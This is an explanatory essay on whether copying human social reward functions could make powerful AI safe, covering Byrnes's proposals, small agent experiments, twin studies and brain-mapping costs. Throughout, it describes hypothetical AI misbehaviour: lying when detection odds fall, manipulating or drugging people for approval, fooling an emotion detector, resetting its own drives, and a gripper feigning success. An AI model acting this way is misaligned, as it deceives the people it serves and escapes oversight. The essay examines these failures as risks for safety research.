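- Drugging everyone gives 50*w* and costs 20 in pride.

The AI helps in secret only if *w* is above 0.1, and it prefers open help to drugging people only if *w* is below 0.51, so any weight between those values is safe. If the AI becomes powerful enough that drugging everyone would give 500*w*, the upper limit drops to about 0.05, and no weight satisfies both conditions.

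The safe range would remain if the harm to the AI's pride from betraying its principles grew along with its power. Byrnes hopes for something like this, because a more intelligent AI would also be better at noticing such a betrayal. The pessimist he imagines worries that the AI would instead shift people's norms in small steps, until nobody found the steps shameful. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but avoidable in principle, though he doesn't know how to find the right balance.

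### Seeking approval by deceit

An AI that simply wanted admiration would have a reason to brainwash people into adoring it, then to alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Even milder forms of the motive depend on the risk of exposure to prevent dishonesty. Byrnes considers himself unusually honest, and when he is tempted to lie he pictures himself getting caught. If that picture were all that kept him honest, an AI with the same motive that was too clever to get caught would have nothing to stop it from lying.

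Byrnes gives two reasons to think there is more to honesty than wanting to avoid disapproval. First, he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he disagrees with them and is sure he is right. He concludes that his pride in being honest matters more to him than other people's reactions. Second, people care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. This evidence comes from one man's introspection and a few familiar habits, so it only weakly supports the claim that such pride would survive in an AI far more powerful than a person. Byrnes himself says it would survive only in a certain kind of setup.

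The source of the pride is part of that setup. An AI could learn to value honesty because it wants the approval of someone honest, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. But Hugh's approving reactions have only his approval in common, and appearing honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would rather the pride grow out of the AI's own likes and dislikes. A man who loves wine tends to admire other people who love it, and so comes to take pride in his own knowledge of wine. In the same way, an AI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to admire people who are clear and truthful, and then take pride in being like them.

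One critic asked how such an AI would choose what to be curious about, and suspected that people choose through a subconscious calculation about status. If so, an AI that copied truth-loving humans would copy the status motive too. Byrnes replied that status is too abstract for the genome to specify as a goal, and that people sometimes stand up for principles when they expect everyone to scorn them. The second point is stronger, but it shows only that status isn't the sole motive.

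His preferred plan is to build an AI with this temperament and have it work out what to do about the danger from superintelligent AI, then talk it over with people. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives seem worse to him.

### Experiments with shared needs

Researchers have tested much simpler rewards of this kind in small simulated worlds. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) bases its simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to a neighbour through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at every step whether to eat it or pass it on, while the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The simulation ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

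The Possessor's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, and its reward is the fall in that drive. If a Possessor with high energy passes its food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. It gets nothing in return, so a selfish agent should always eat. Yoshida and Man then added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's. Feeding a Partner with low energy now lowers the combined drive by about 1.47, which far outweighs the expected rise of 0.29.

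The experiment had four versions of the Possessor, with 20 runs of each. One could observe the Partner's energy, one shared its drive, one did both and one did neither. Only the versions that shared the Partner's drive learned to feed it. Of these, the one that could also see the Partner's energy passed food more often when that energy was low.

In a harder test, the Possessor had to carry the food along a row of five squares and infer the Partner's energy from its "expression", a set of five numbers. The same fixed function turned energy into expression in both agents. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied this mapping to the Partner. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived, with ranges where Yoshida and Man tested two ways of showing the Possessor its Partner's state.

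| Possessor | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shares the Partner's drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The simulations are clear evidence that knowing about a need doesn't by itself lead an agent to help, at least when the reward doesn't depend on that need. It is less surprising that agents helped when the programmers had put helping into the reward. The method of reading expressions resembles Byrnes's proposal for empathy, but it worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way. An AI wouldn't share a human body, so its own states might be a poor guide to ours. The Partner also couldn't fake an expression, and the Possessor could change the Partner's expression only by feeding it. The simulations therefore couldn't show whether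 an agent would rather alter the Partner's expression directly than relieve its need.

Giving agents a hand-designed dislike of inequality also led them to cooperate in the orchard games. But an agent can reduce inequality by making the better-off poorer, so this drive needs as much screening as the others.

### Experiments with a satiable reward

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a chance to tamper, which the food-sharing agents lacked. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of nearly 1 if they were quick. They also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, initially 0.75.

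The agents' extra reward was the fall in this drive, so its total was capped. If the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.25, up to 0.5 and then down to 0, the rewards are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.5, which add up to 0.75. An agent can't collect more than that in total, however long it plays, which makes satiable drives look safe.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. The best strategy was still to reach the goal. An agent that reset its needs once or twice and then solved the puzzle could earn at least 1.46 on every layout tested, nearly twice the maximum from relief alone. But only 2 of 80 agents trained with the reset action learned to solve the puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 trained without it. In a second puzzle, the number that learned to solve it fell from 20 of 20 to none when the action was added.

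The agents acted almost at random and didn't become addicted in any obvious way. They pressed the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing at random would press it on 14%. Their needs stayed low, and they never learned the task. In one setting, 11 of 20 agents solved the puzzle with the goal's reward alone and all 20 solved it with the satiable reward added, but only 1 of 20 did once they could also reset their needs. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 solved it again, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 did.

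This result only partly supports the roadmap's hopes. The ceiling limited how much the agents could gain by tampering, and an idle machine is much less dangerous than one that turns the planet into paperclips. But the bounded reward didn't keep the agents doing what their designer wanted, and a developer with an idle product would be under pressure to strengthen its drives. The experiments used small puzzles and a standard learning algorithm, and they come from a single-author preprint in which 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. A more capable agent might find the better strategy of resetting its needs once and then doing its task. It might also find ways to avoid the charge.

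### Does any reward stay safe under strong optimization?

A more general objection applies to every reward in this family. The reward only stands in for what people want, and a strong enough optimizer will find situations where the reward is high but people don't get what they want. Suppose one plan in a million fools the AI's emotion detector and scores 100, while the best honest plan scores 10. An AI that considers ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the deceptive one, but an AI that considers ten million will almost certainly find it. The reward is the same in both cases, so testing it on only ten plans would almost certainly make it look safe.

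An AI whose reward depends on its thoughts could still manipulate that reward by manipulating its thoughts. A critic asked Byrnes what would stop a group of agents with a drive for admiration from admiring one another all day. He answered that easy admiration soon stops being exciting, and that admirers have to give up other things they want to defer to someone. Those checks seem to work reasonably well among people, but an AI that could edit its own code could edit them too. The same critic found it plausible that people, after enough reflection, would choose to stimulate their reward directly.

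Byrnes's main answer is that the human reward function sometimes produces people who are kind and honest, so at least one such function is possible. That is a good reason to study our reward function, but humans have never optimized their rewards with nearly as much power as he imagines an AI having. His pessimist suspects that human culture is drifting towards reward hacking. Byrnes accepts that there may be no reward function that makes a powerful AI care about us, and says this would be useful to know.

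### Which AI systems this applies to

This matters most if future AI systems learn mainly by acting and receiving rewards. Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI is entering an "era of experience" in which agents will learn this way. Their proposal includes a flexible system for adjusting the reward function. Byrnes objects that adjusting it helps only if some of the available settings produce a safe AI.

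In Asterisk, Marblestone writes that he expects some of the most relevant insights for alignment to come from studying how the brain's steering subsystem teaches its learner. His view is most convincing for an AI with a similar division between learner and reward. Today's language models get much of their behaviour from text that people wrote, so they pick up a lot about sympathy and honesty without any innate drives. If such systems turn out to be enough, there will be much less need to copy human drives.

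Language models also go through reinforcement learning, and a designer could add something like Sympathy Reward at that stage. Byrnes thinks his argument about undetected lies would apply to these models too if their abilities came to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning. But a model trained on a large amount of human text already has learned motives of a sort, and nobody has shown how a new drive would interact with them.

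### Could the AI suffer?

If designers copy pain, fear or loneliness into an AI, they may create something that suffers. Leaving pain out may be difficult, even though an AI has no body to protect. If empathy reuses circuits that learned from the agent's own feelings, as Byrnes proposes, an AI that has never felt pain may be unable to recognize it in people. Finding and labelling emotion concepts from the outside would avoid the need to give the AI these feelings, which is a reason to prefer that method regardless of how well it works.

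Rewriting the reward function might not reduce any suffering the AI has. A designer could replace a penalty for being in need with a reward for relief. The two thirsty mice differed in this way, yet they made the same choices and had the same prediction errors. The change might spare the AI a great deal of suffering if suffering depends on negative rewards, but it wouldn't help if suffering depends on prediction errors. Researchers don't know which of these, if either, matters for experience in people, let alone in machines.

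Byrnes considers the subjective experience of a single short-lived AI much less important than the effects of its decisions on everyone else. That ranking is reasonable for one experimental system, but companies copy successful software, and a reward function that made one AI miserable would do the same to every copy that kept learning from that function.

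## Would human rewards give human values to an AI with a different upbringing?

If a designer recovered the human reward function and wrote the drives worth having into an AI, the AI's values would still depend on its experiences, as the child's did with the ice-cream van. Byrnes's own proposal is that the right social instincts plus the right life experience give an AI with prosocial values. On this account, a person's values come from rewards, a learning algorithm and a life. An AI could share the rewards and the learning algorithm but not the life, and nobody knows how much of what we call human values would still develop.

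### How an AI's life would differ

A child cannot feed herself for years. The adults around her are stronger than she is, and the other children are about as strong. People notice her clumsy lies, and other children stop playing with her when she is cruel. An AI might have no body to look after and no peers with similar abilities. It could run as many copies at once, and it might end up with power over the people who trained it.

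It would probably also think much faster than a person. Byrnes points out that computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons operate. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, an AI could think 1,000 times faster and get through 20 years of experience in about a week, though he considers the true figure very uncertain. At that speed, a ten-second pause in a conversation would last nearly three hours for the AI. If it needed 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, that would take 30 weeks, day and night, and a rival company that skipped it would finish first.

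Byrnes therefore hopes that an AI could learn mostly by watching people, since developers can speed up videos, although Approval Reward would still require live people. He cites anthropological work suggesting that adults in most cultures do little explicit teaching. One commenter objected that babies seem to learn much better from interacting with people than from just watching them.

Byrnes expects an AI to differ from people in many ways, including its drives, because researchers may at best recover the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of our social behaviour. He concludes that we couldn't predict its behaviour just by looking at people and would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions. He adds that no one has yet written the textbook on this. He also doesn't assume that greater intelligence makes an agent kinder, since he sees no obvious connection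 between the two in people.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI safety researchers, proposed one such theory, shard theory, in 2022. It starts from assumptions close to Byrnes's: the fine wiring of the cortex is roughly random at first, the cortex learns by predicting what comes next, and rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led to them. Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that the genome can't find the brain's learned concept of death, so it can't directly make anyone afraid of death. Byrnes responded to the same symbol grounding problem by looking for special circuits that connect innate social drives to learned concepts. Pope and Turner put more weight on experience and suspect that fairly simple rewards are enough.

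Their main example is a baby who gets a sip of apple juice. Sugar is innately rewarding, so the reward strengthens what she has just done, such as reaching for a pouch in front of her. Once she can keep track of things out of sight, it also strengthens turning round to get a pouch behind her. Over time she acquires a cluster of juice-related habits and plans, which Pope and Turner call a shard. The shard influences her most in situations like those where she got juice before, and it steers her towards juice rather than towards the reward signal. Years later she might learn that an electrode could stimulate her sugar reward directly, but her juice shard would weigh against using it, because she would foresee drinking less juice.

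Pope and Turner use the same idea to explain why most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. People have mostly been rewarded for helping others face to face, so their urge to help is strongest in those situations. An AI could receive the same reward for helping but encounter people only through text requests, millions of them a day. If the theory is right, its concern might be strongest for the person making the request and weak for everybody else it affected.

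Pope and Turner use a made-up claim, that tall sunflowers make people timid, to show that the theory can't explain every possible observation. Nothing in most people's history of rewards would connect sunflowers with timidity, so the theory doesn't predict the effect. But Pope conceded in an interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, that most of the theory's successes are explanations of things people already knew about humans. That makes the theory much less useful as a guide to an unfamiliar kind of upbringing.

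One critic doubted that we can learn much about powerful AI from the human case. People grow up among equals who can reward and punish them, and the critic thought this was what made them cooperative. Turner replied that what matters is the rewards, not whether they come from equals. Because developers choose an AI's rewards, they have far more control over it than society has over any person. The critic answered that rewards based on human judgement also teach deception, and gave the example of a robot gripper that seemed to pick up an object by placing its hand in front of the camera. Turner is probably right that an AI wouldn't need equals in order to receive good rewards. But its supervisors would still have to distinguish good behaviour from a convincing imitation, which would be harder with a very capable AI than it is for parents of small children.

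Shard theorists think that experience shapes values, but they don't try to reproduce a human childhood, and Pope gave AXRP three reasons. He thinks that today's training, in which a model first predicts text and then learns from rewards, already resembles the brain's learning in most of the ways that matter. Researchers like him also can't afford experiments at anything near the scale of a brain. Finally, he doesn't want to copy everything about people. For example, a person can become a hedonist by thinking about moral philosophy for a while, with no outward sign of the change. Pope prefers a system such as GPT-4, whose weights change only when developers train it on text they can inspect. The kind of AI Byrnes worries about would lack that advantage because it would keep learning from its own thoughts.

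### What twins can tell us

Twin studies seem at first to support the plan to copy human rewards, because they suggest that what people inherit matters a great deal and that the family they grow up in matters less than most parents think.

The method compares identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If *h*² is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes and *c*² is the share that comes from the environment twins have in common, the expected correlations are

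$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

If identical twins correlate at 0.66 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.41, doubling the gap gives a heritability of 0.50, which leaves 0.16 for the shared environment and 0.34 for everything else. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out that the 0.34 includes measurement error, mutations during a person's life and other chance events as well as individual experience. The method assumes, among other things, that fraternal twins' environments are as alike as identical twins' and that genes don't change how an environment affects a person.

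These invented numbers are close to the real averages. In 2015 Polderman and colleagues pooled 2,748 publications on almost 18,000 traits, covering more than 14.5 million twin pairs. *Missing compared to what?* gives their averages across all traits as 0.49 for genes and 0.17 for the shared environment. Polderman and colleagues considered the data inconsistent with a substantial influence from the shared environment. But the estimate of that influence depends partly on the method. For cognitive traits, one method puts it at 0.10 and another at 0.18.

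We can learn rather little about values in particular from an average of this kind, because honesty and compassion are a small part of what it covers. According to *Majority of human traits do not show evidence for sex-specific genetic and environmental effects*, which used the same database, the data come from virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, and the categories come from official classifications of diseases and of human functioning.

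Byrnes nevertheless accepts the broad finding for personality and argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that it fits a brain that learns its values. People inherit slightly different reward functions, and each person gradually settles into whatever suits their own. Parents have little influence on this. In his illustration, a child who enjoys defiance might have 3,000 rewarding defiant thoughts a day, while her parents praise her a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and she may not even like the praise. After she leaves home, she tries other jobs, friends and cities, and finds out what she likes. Byrnes thinks the things that do last from childhood, such as regional accents and certain phobias, are exceptions.

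A trait can be heritable even if people don't inherit a reward for it. A commenter gave the example of somebody who inherits a small, weak body and learns to be anxious because aggressive people are more dangerous to him. Genes would then predict his anxiety, even though his reward function was ordinary. An AI with his rewards but no body to injure would have no reason to learn the same anxiety.

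If Byrnes is right that people go on adjusting to their surroundings throughout their lives, a good childhood can't be enough to keep them decent as adults. Their adult surroundings must also help, and those always include other people whom they need and who can object to what they do. An AI that went on learning after training would adjust to its surroundings too. If it were then much more powerful than anyone around it, its upbringing might have little effect on how it behaved.

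### Heritability outside the normal range

In *Rethinking heritability*, Gamma and Liebrenz describe heritability in behaviour genetics as a trait's genetic variance divided by its total variance in a population. This ratio doesn't cover environments that the population never experienced.

Suppose a person's kindness score is a genetic part plus the warmth of their home, and each unit of warmth adds one point. Among ordinary families, the genetic part has a standard deviation of 2 and warmth has a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so heritability is 4/5, or 80%, and a twin study would suggest that homes make little difference. But a child raised in a place with ten fewer units of warmth than average would score ten points lower than she would have in an average home, a drop of five genetic standard deviations. If every home were equally warm, heritability would rise to 100%,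 even though each unit of warmth would still add one point.

Byrnes has the same reservation and accepts the twin findings only for the typical range of childhoods, excluding flagrant abuse and neglect. An upbringing as software would be much further outside that range than an upbringing in an unusually strict family.

Heritability gives an even odder result for AI. If a thousand copies of one AI had the same reward function but were trained in different places, the heritability of honesty among them would be zero, because they would differ only in their training. This would be true even if none of them could have become honest without that reward function.

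The same drive may also have different effects under different upbringings. A strong wish for approval might make a child helpful in a family that values helpfulness, but make an AI manipulative on a website that counts clicks. The standard twin method assumes that such interactions between genes and environment are minimal.

*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics. It objects, among other things, that the theory implies genes shape the brain mostly before birth. Byrnes, who doesn't speak for shard theory, replied that he firmly believes the innate reward function itself changes with age, citing the rise in sex drive at puberty. If he is right, a designer would have to copy when each drive changes as well as the drives themselves. It isn't obvious what should determine that timing in an AI that goes through 20 years of experience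 in a week, or that never grows up in any recognizable sense.

### Unusual childhoods

The nearest human evidence comes from severely deprived childhoods. Byrnes points to feral children, who grew up with little or no human contact, and to children in Romanian orphanages. These cases show that innate drives don't produce normal human values by themselves. They are hard to interpret beyond that, because the children lacked affection, conversation, play and much else at the same time. One commenter guessed that feral children's main problem is that they can't think in language, and that their values and biases are mostly intact. If so, an AI might avoid this problem, since it could read every book ever written. But its upbringing would still be unlike any child's, with an enormous amount of language and possibly no caregiver.

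People have also tried human upbringing without human drives by raising wolves or chimpanzees from birth in affectionate homes. Byrnes notes that these stories often end in terrible injuries, and he uses them to argue against the popular suggestion that we should simply raise an AI in a loving family. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a related argument. He argued that children who grow up kind because their parents were kind are showing an inherited response to kindness, which a machine would lack unless someone built it in. If a machine's only goal were to make paperclips, a kind upbringing would not change that goal.

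This is a good argument against relying on upbringing alone, but it doesn't show that human drives would be enough. Showing that would require the opposite experiment, with human rewards and a very unhuman life. The animal stories are also anecdotes, and a chimpanzee differs from a human in its body and capacity for learning as well as its rewards. Songbirds are a slightly better comparison, because birds with the same innate rule come to prefer different songs when they have different tutors.

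David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly have proposed building human-like social drives into an AI and then raising it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but doubts that it is practical or necessary. Another suggestion was to raise the AI in a simulation among AIs that already behave well. Byrnes replied that if the first generation's values differed slightly from human ones, each later generation would probably drift further, and that simulated companions might teach lessons that don't carry over to people.

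Human history gives some idea of how much values can vary among people who share the same drives. Some people have owned slaves and others have campaigned to free them, though their genes were much the same. American opinion on same-sex marriage went from broad opposition to majority support within a few decades, much too quickly for genetic change to explain. Byrnes takes differences like these as evidence that culture systematically shapes what people think a good life is.

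Others, including Sarma and Hay, think human values differ less than they appear to. The commenter who wrote about feral children suspected that people mostly respond to social incentives rather than absorb their culture's values. On that view, the slave owner and the abolitionist had similar underlying values. This may be partly true, but it wouldn't make a powerful AI much safer, since its incentives could change too.

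### One reward, several goals

Machine learning researchers can study the question more directly, because they can give many systems the same reward and vary their experiences. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that merely coincided with the rewarded one in training, then competently pursues that goal in a different setting.

Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze. It trains in 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is always in the top right corner. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to be in the top right corner would both collect 1,000, so the reward would not favor either one. If the cheese were somewhere else in ten of the mazes, the mouse that wants the corner would collect 990, but training might take a long time to act on such a small difference. In a maze with the cheese at the bottom left, the first mouse would get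 the cheese and the second would go to the empty top right corner, even though the designer's reward function was correct.

Turner and his students studied a program of roughly this kind, which moves a simulated mouse through a maze with cheese in it. According to Pope, they found parts of its internal activity that they could alter to send the mouse wherever they liked. So they could locate and change the learned goal in the program itself, separately from the reward that had produced it.

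Metoyer's experiments with satiable drives show how much a small change in the surroundings can matter, since one extra action stopped nearly all the agents from learning the puzzle. This changed what the agents learned to do, which isn't quite the same as changing their goals, but anyone who had tested the reward only without that action would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Pope described to AXRP a language model that researchers had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. It steered conversations towards wedding parties, and when it couldn't find a way to do that, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party. People also like happy occasions, but hardly anyone talks about nothing else. They get bored, their friends get bored, and other rewards pull them elsewhere. An AI with a drive for other people's happiness copied from humans would need something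 like those checks.

Training text is the closest thing a language model has to an upbringing, because the model learns from it before receiving any reward. In one experiment that Pope discussed, researchers at Anthropic used a reward model to grade portions of the training text and inserted codes marking the grades. The language model learned to continue each passage to match its code, so developers could later steer it by supplying the code for good text. This is a little like raising a child who hears many lies but is always told that they are lies. Pope thought that a good enough model with a good enough prompt could do the same without the codes, because ordinary text already contains many clues about which behaviour people approve of.

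The AI in Byrnes's scenario would have human drives without a human upbringing. Today's models differ from it most in this respect, since they lack those drives but get the products of a human upbringing through text.

Pope has worked on a way to find out how a change in training affects a model. His group planned to hold huge numbers of conversations with two versions of a model and have software sort them by topic and attitude. If 80% of the conversations that were unusually enthusiastic about geese came from the retrained version, the training had probably made it fonder of geese, an effect nobody would have thought to check for. In principle, the same method could compare AIs that have the same reward function but different upbringings. But it would detect differences in what the AIs say, and two AIs that both behave well under observation could still have different reasons for doing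 so.

### Honesty when nobody can check

Byrnes's worry about honesty is a hard case of this kind. The AI in the earlier example gains 1 from a lie and loses 10 if someone notices, and it learned not to lie while people caught 20% of its lies. Suppose it later works on its own and is so capable that people would catch only 1%, so lying gains 0.9 on average. Whether it then lies depends on what it learned in the first setting, where at least three different lessons would have made it honest.

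| What the AI learned | When people catch 20% of lies | When people catch 1% |
|---|---|---|
| To weigh up the risk each time | Honest | Lies at once |
| That lying usually turns out badly | Honest | Honest until it tries a lie |
| To dislike being a liar | Honest | Honest while the dislike lasts |

The AI that weighs the risk will lie whenever it estimates that the chance of detection is below 10%. This isn't a flaw in its learning, since it understood the reward perfectly.

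The second AI acts from habit. It values lying at −1 because that was the average result, and it doesn't consider the odds of being caught. If it never lies again, it will never discover that those odds have changed. But if it lies once by mistake and nobody notices, the result is 1 where it expected −1, an error of 2. If it corrects its prediction by half the error, it now values lying at 0. After a second unnoticed lie, it values lying at 0.5. There is a 98% chance that both lies go unnoticed.

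Under shard theory, this habit would also depend on the situation. It formed in exchanges with supervisors, so it should be strongest in similar exchanges and weaker in, say, a negotiation between two AIs that no person will read.

The third AI finds the thought of being a liar unpleasant in itself. If this dislike subtracts 1.5 from the value of each lie, lying in the second setting is worth 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, and the AI stays honest. Byrnes hopes pride would have this effect, but he debates with himself whether it would last. His pessimistic side thinks that pride has to be renewed by real approval and a real possibility of disgrace, since people tend to start behaving badly when they are isolated or when nobody can check their power. If the dislike faded by 10% for every month without such contact, it would fall to 0.89 after five months, and lying would have a positive value again.

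His optimist answers by citing Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for some 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute, and one politician is weak evidence. The optimist's other idea is better. If people do need this kind of contact, some mechanism must create the need, and a designer who found that mechanism might be able to switch it off.

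There is some reason to think humans learn the third lesson fairly often. One commenter on shard theory argued that there are probably no perfect psychopaths, who would behave impeccably in nearly every situation and deceive only in the few that matter most. People of bad character seem to give themselves away even when they know someone is judging them. The commenter attributed this to humans having evolved among judges of about equal ability, and noted that the protection would weaken as an AI became better at faking good character than people are at detecting the deception.

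Childhood may help as well. Small children lie clumsily, so for several years adults catch a large share of their lies. By the time they can lie well, many already think of themselves as honest. Developers could try to copy this by rewarding honesty early and then freezing the AI's motives before it became a skilled liar. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. Developers would also have little time. If an AI went through 20 years of experience in a week, the five years from age three to eight would take less than two days.

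## Checking a recovered objective, and how long the work would take

A proposed reward function for an animal may fit all the data used to find it and still be wrong, because different reward functions can produce the same data. Researchers therefore need to test it on new data. Some of these tests are already possible for simple rewards in small animals. Others need data that nobody has for any mammal, and collecting them may take longer than building powerful AI.

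### Predicting new choices and recordings

The easiest test is to predict what an animal will do, or how its neurons will respond, in a situation not used in the fitting. For example, in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for homeostatic rewards, the reward for a drink is the amount by which it reduces the animal's drive. The first drink reduces the drive from 16 to 9 in a mouse 4 units short of water, a reward of 7, and from 36 to 25 in a mouse 6 units short, a reward of 11. The formula therefore predicts that an unexpected drink will cause a dopamine response about 1.6 times as large in the thirstier mouse, provided the neurons don't rescale their responses. If every drink were equally rewarding until the mouse was full, the responses would be the same size.

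Researchers have passed modest versions of this test. In mice exploring an arena, rewards inferred from behaviour alone correlated with dopamine at about 0.3. A better test would be to fit the reward function in one maze and use it to predict choices in another with different walls. Amin and Singh showed how useful extra mazes can be, but only in simulation.

### Switching a circuit off

Predictions of this kind can't distinguish a mouse that enjoys relief from one that suffers from thirst, but interfering with the circuit that supplies the reward could. With γ at 0.9, a suffering mouse with a drive of 16 has a reward of −1.6 at every moment. If researchers briefly silenced the neurons responsible, the mouse's reward would be 1.6 higher than it expected, and its dopamine neurons should fire more. A mouse that enjoys relief has no such penalty while it waits, so researchers would have no penalty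 signal to silence.

Researchers often switch reward circuits on and off, usually to find out what a circuit does. This is easiest in flies, where activating reward dopamine neurons while a fly smells an odour can make that odour attractive. The test would require using a reward function to predict the size of the effect in advance, and apparently nobody has done that with a complete function, even for sugar in flies.

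*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons on simulating whole brains, describes a related success. In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model with the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. Simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons produced a feeding response, and the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, the researchers had silenced most of the simulated brain, and the model didn't learn, so it doesn't capture how sugar trains a fly.

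### Trying the function on other animals

A function fitted to one mouse may not describe others. To test this, researchers could fit it to nine mice and predict the behaviour of a tenth, letting only a few numbers vary between mice, such as how consistently each one picks the option it values more. Rajagopalan and colleagues came close to this test with their 18 foraging flies, but the best-fitting learning rule differed from fly to fly.

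Differences between the sexes could matter too. According to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, a comparison of male and female maps found 289 neurons unique to males, 71 unique to females, and 138 that both sexes have but that differ in shape and connections. Only two complete fly maps exist, so researchers can't yet say how much two flies of the same sex differ.

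Some differences between individuals should not count as failures. For songbirds with different tutors, the test has to apply to the rule they share.

### Raising a simulated animal

A harder test is to give the recovered function to a simulated newborn, in surroundings like those of the real animal, and see whether it develops normally. A simulated gosling should learn to follow its mother, and it should also learn to follow a boot if a boot is all it sees in the critical hours after hatching. Raising it with a boot is the better test, because a programmer could produce normal behaviour by rewarding the gosling for following geese.

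Nobody seems to have raised a simulated animal on a reward function recovered from a real one. The closest success is Zhuang and colleagues' work training networks on children's head-camera video, which concerns the cortex's objective and not its rewards. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey learned all their behaviour from inherited rewards, but those rewards came from simulated evolution.

Songbirds would be a good place to start, since researchers know roughly what a young bird compares its song with. But a failed test would be hard to interpret, because the error could be in the reward, the simulated brain or the simulated childhood. Schons notes that no existing brain model combines a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, hormones and connections that change with experience, and he thinks a faithful simulation needs all of them.

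### Giving the function to a strong learner

All of these tests check whether researchers have found the animal's reward function. An AI designer also needs to know whether people would be safe if a much stronger learner optimized that function. People might be unsafe even if the function were perfectly accurate. To test this, designers could train increasingly strong learners on the function in simulated worlds that offer chances to cheat. They would measure the simulated people's welfare separately and watch for learners whose reward kept rising while the people did worse.

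Weak learners give limited reassurance. In the earlier example, one plan in a million fooled the AI's emotion detector. A learner that considers 100,000 plans has about a 10% chance of finding such a plan in one run, so thirty independent runs would have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw. But repeated runs help only if a stronger learner considers more plans of the same kind. If it can consider plans that the weaker one never would, no number of runs with the weaker one will reveal them.

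Metoyer's puzzles are a small version of this test, and the satiable reward failed it when agents could reset their own needs. Metoyer designed that reward by hand. This test, too, seems not to have been run on a reward recovered from any animal.

### What a mammalian wiring map would cost

To predict what silencing a circuit will do, researchers have to know which circuits supply the reward. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. The largest maps so far cover pieces of cortex and leave out the deeper structures that matter most for reward.

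One proposal would have the US Congress spend $150 million over five years to map five small brains. Two would come from mice, one male and one female. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. Circuits common to all of them would be good candidates for basic mammalian drives. But with only one vole, a difference from the mice might be peculiar to that individual rather than typical of its species.

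Other estimates for a mouse brain vary widely. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published the highest of these in 2023, and Schons summarizes its figures.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | One mouse, with electron microscopes | $7.2–21.3 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Schons | One mouse, with newer methods | About $100 million | About 5 years |
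| Marblestone and Payne | Five small mammals, with newer methods | $150 million | 5 years |

Most of the difference comes from proofreading. Software that traces neurons through the images often breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct the mistakes. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that a mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years of this work. That could be too low, since Schons says a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and at that rate 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million working years.

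Newer methods are meant to remove most of this labour. According to Schons, Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce Wellcome's $7–21 billion estimate for proofreading to roughly $90–260 million, although imaging would cost another $200–300 million. Schons's own estimate is in the low hundreds of millions for a first mouse map and tens of millions for later ones.

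E11 Bio, the nonprofit that Payne runs, wants to make the neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers inject viruses that make each neuron produce a random subset of 18 marker proteins. They then swell the tissue so an ordinary light microscope can resolve its details, and stain it for one group of proteins after another. Each neuron's combination works like a barcode, which lets software reconnect a neuron across a damaged patch. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, report that this let them trace labelled neurons eight times as far without an error.

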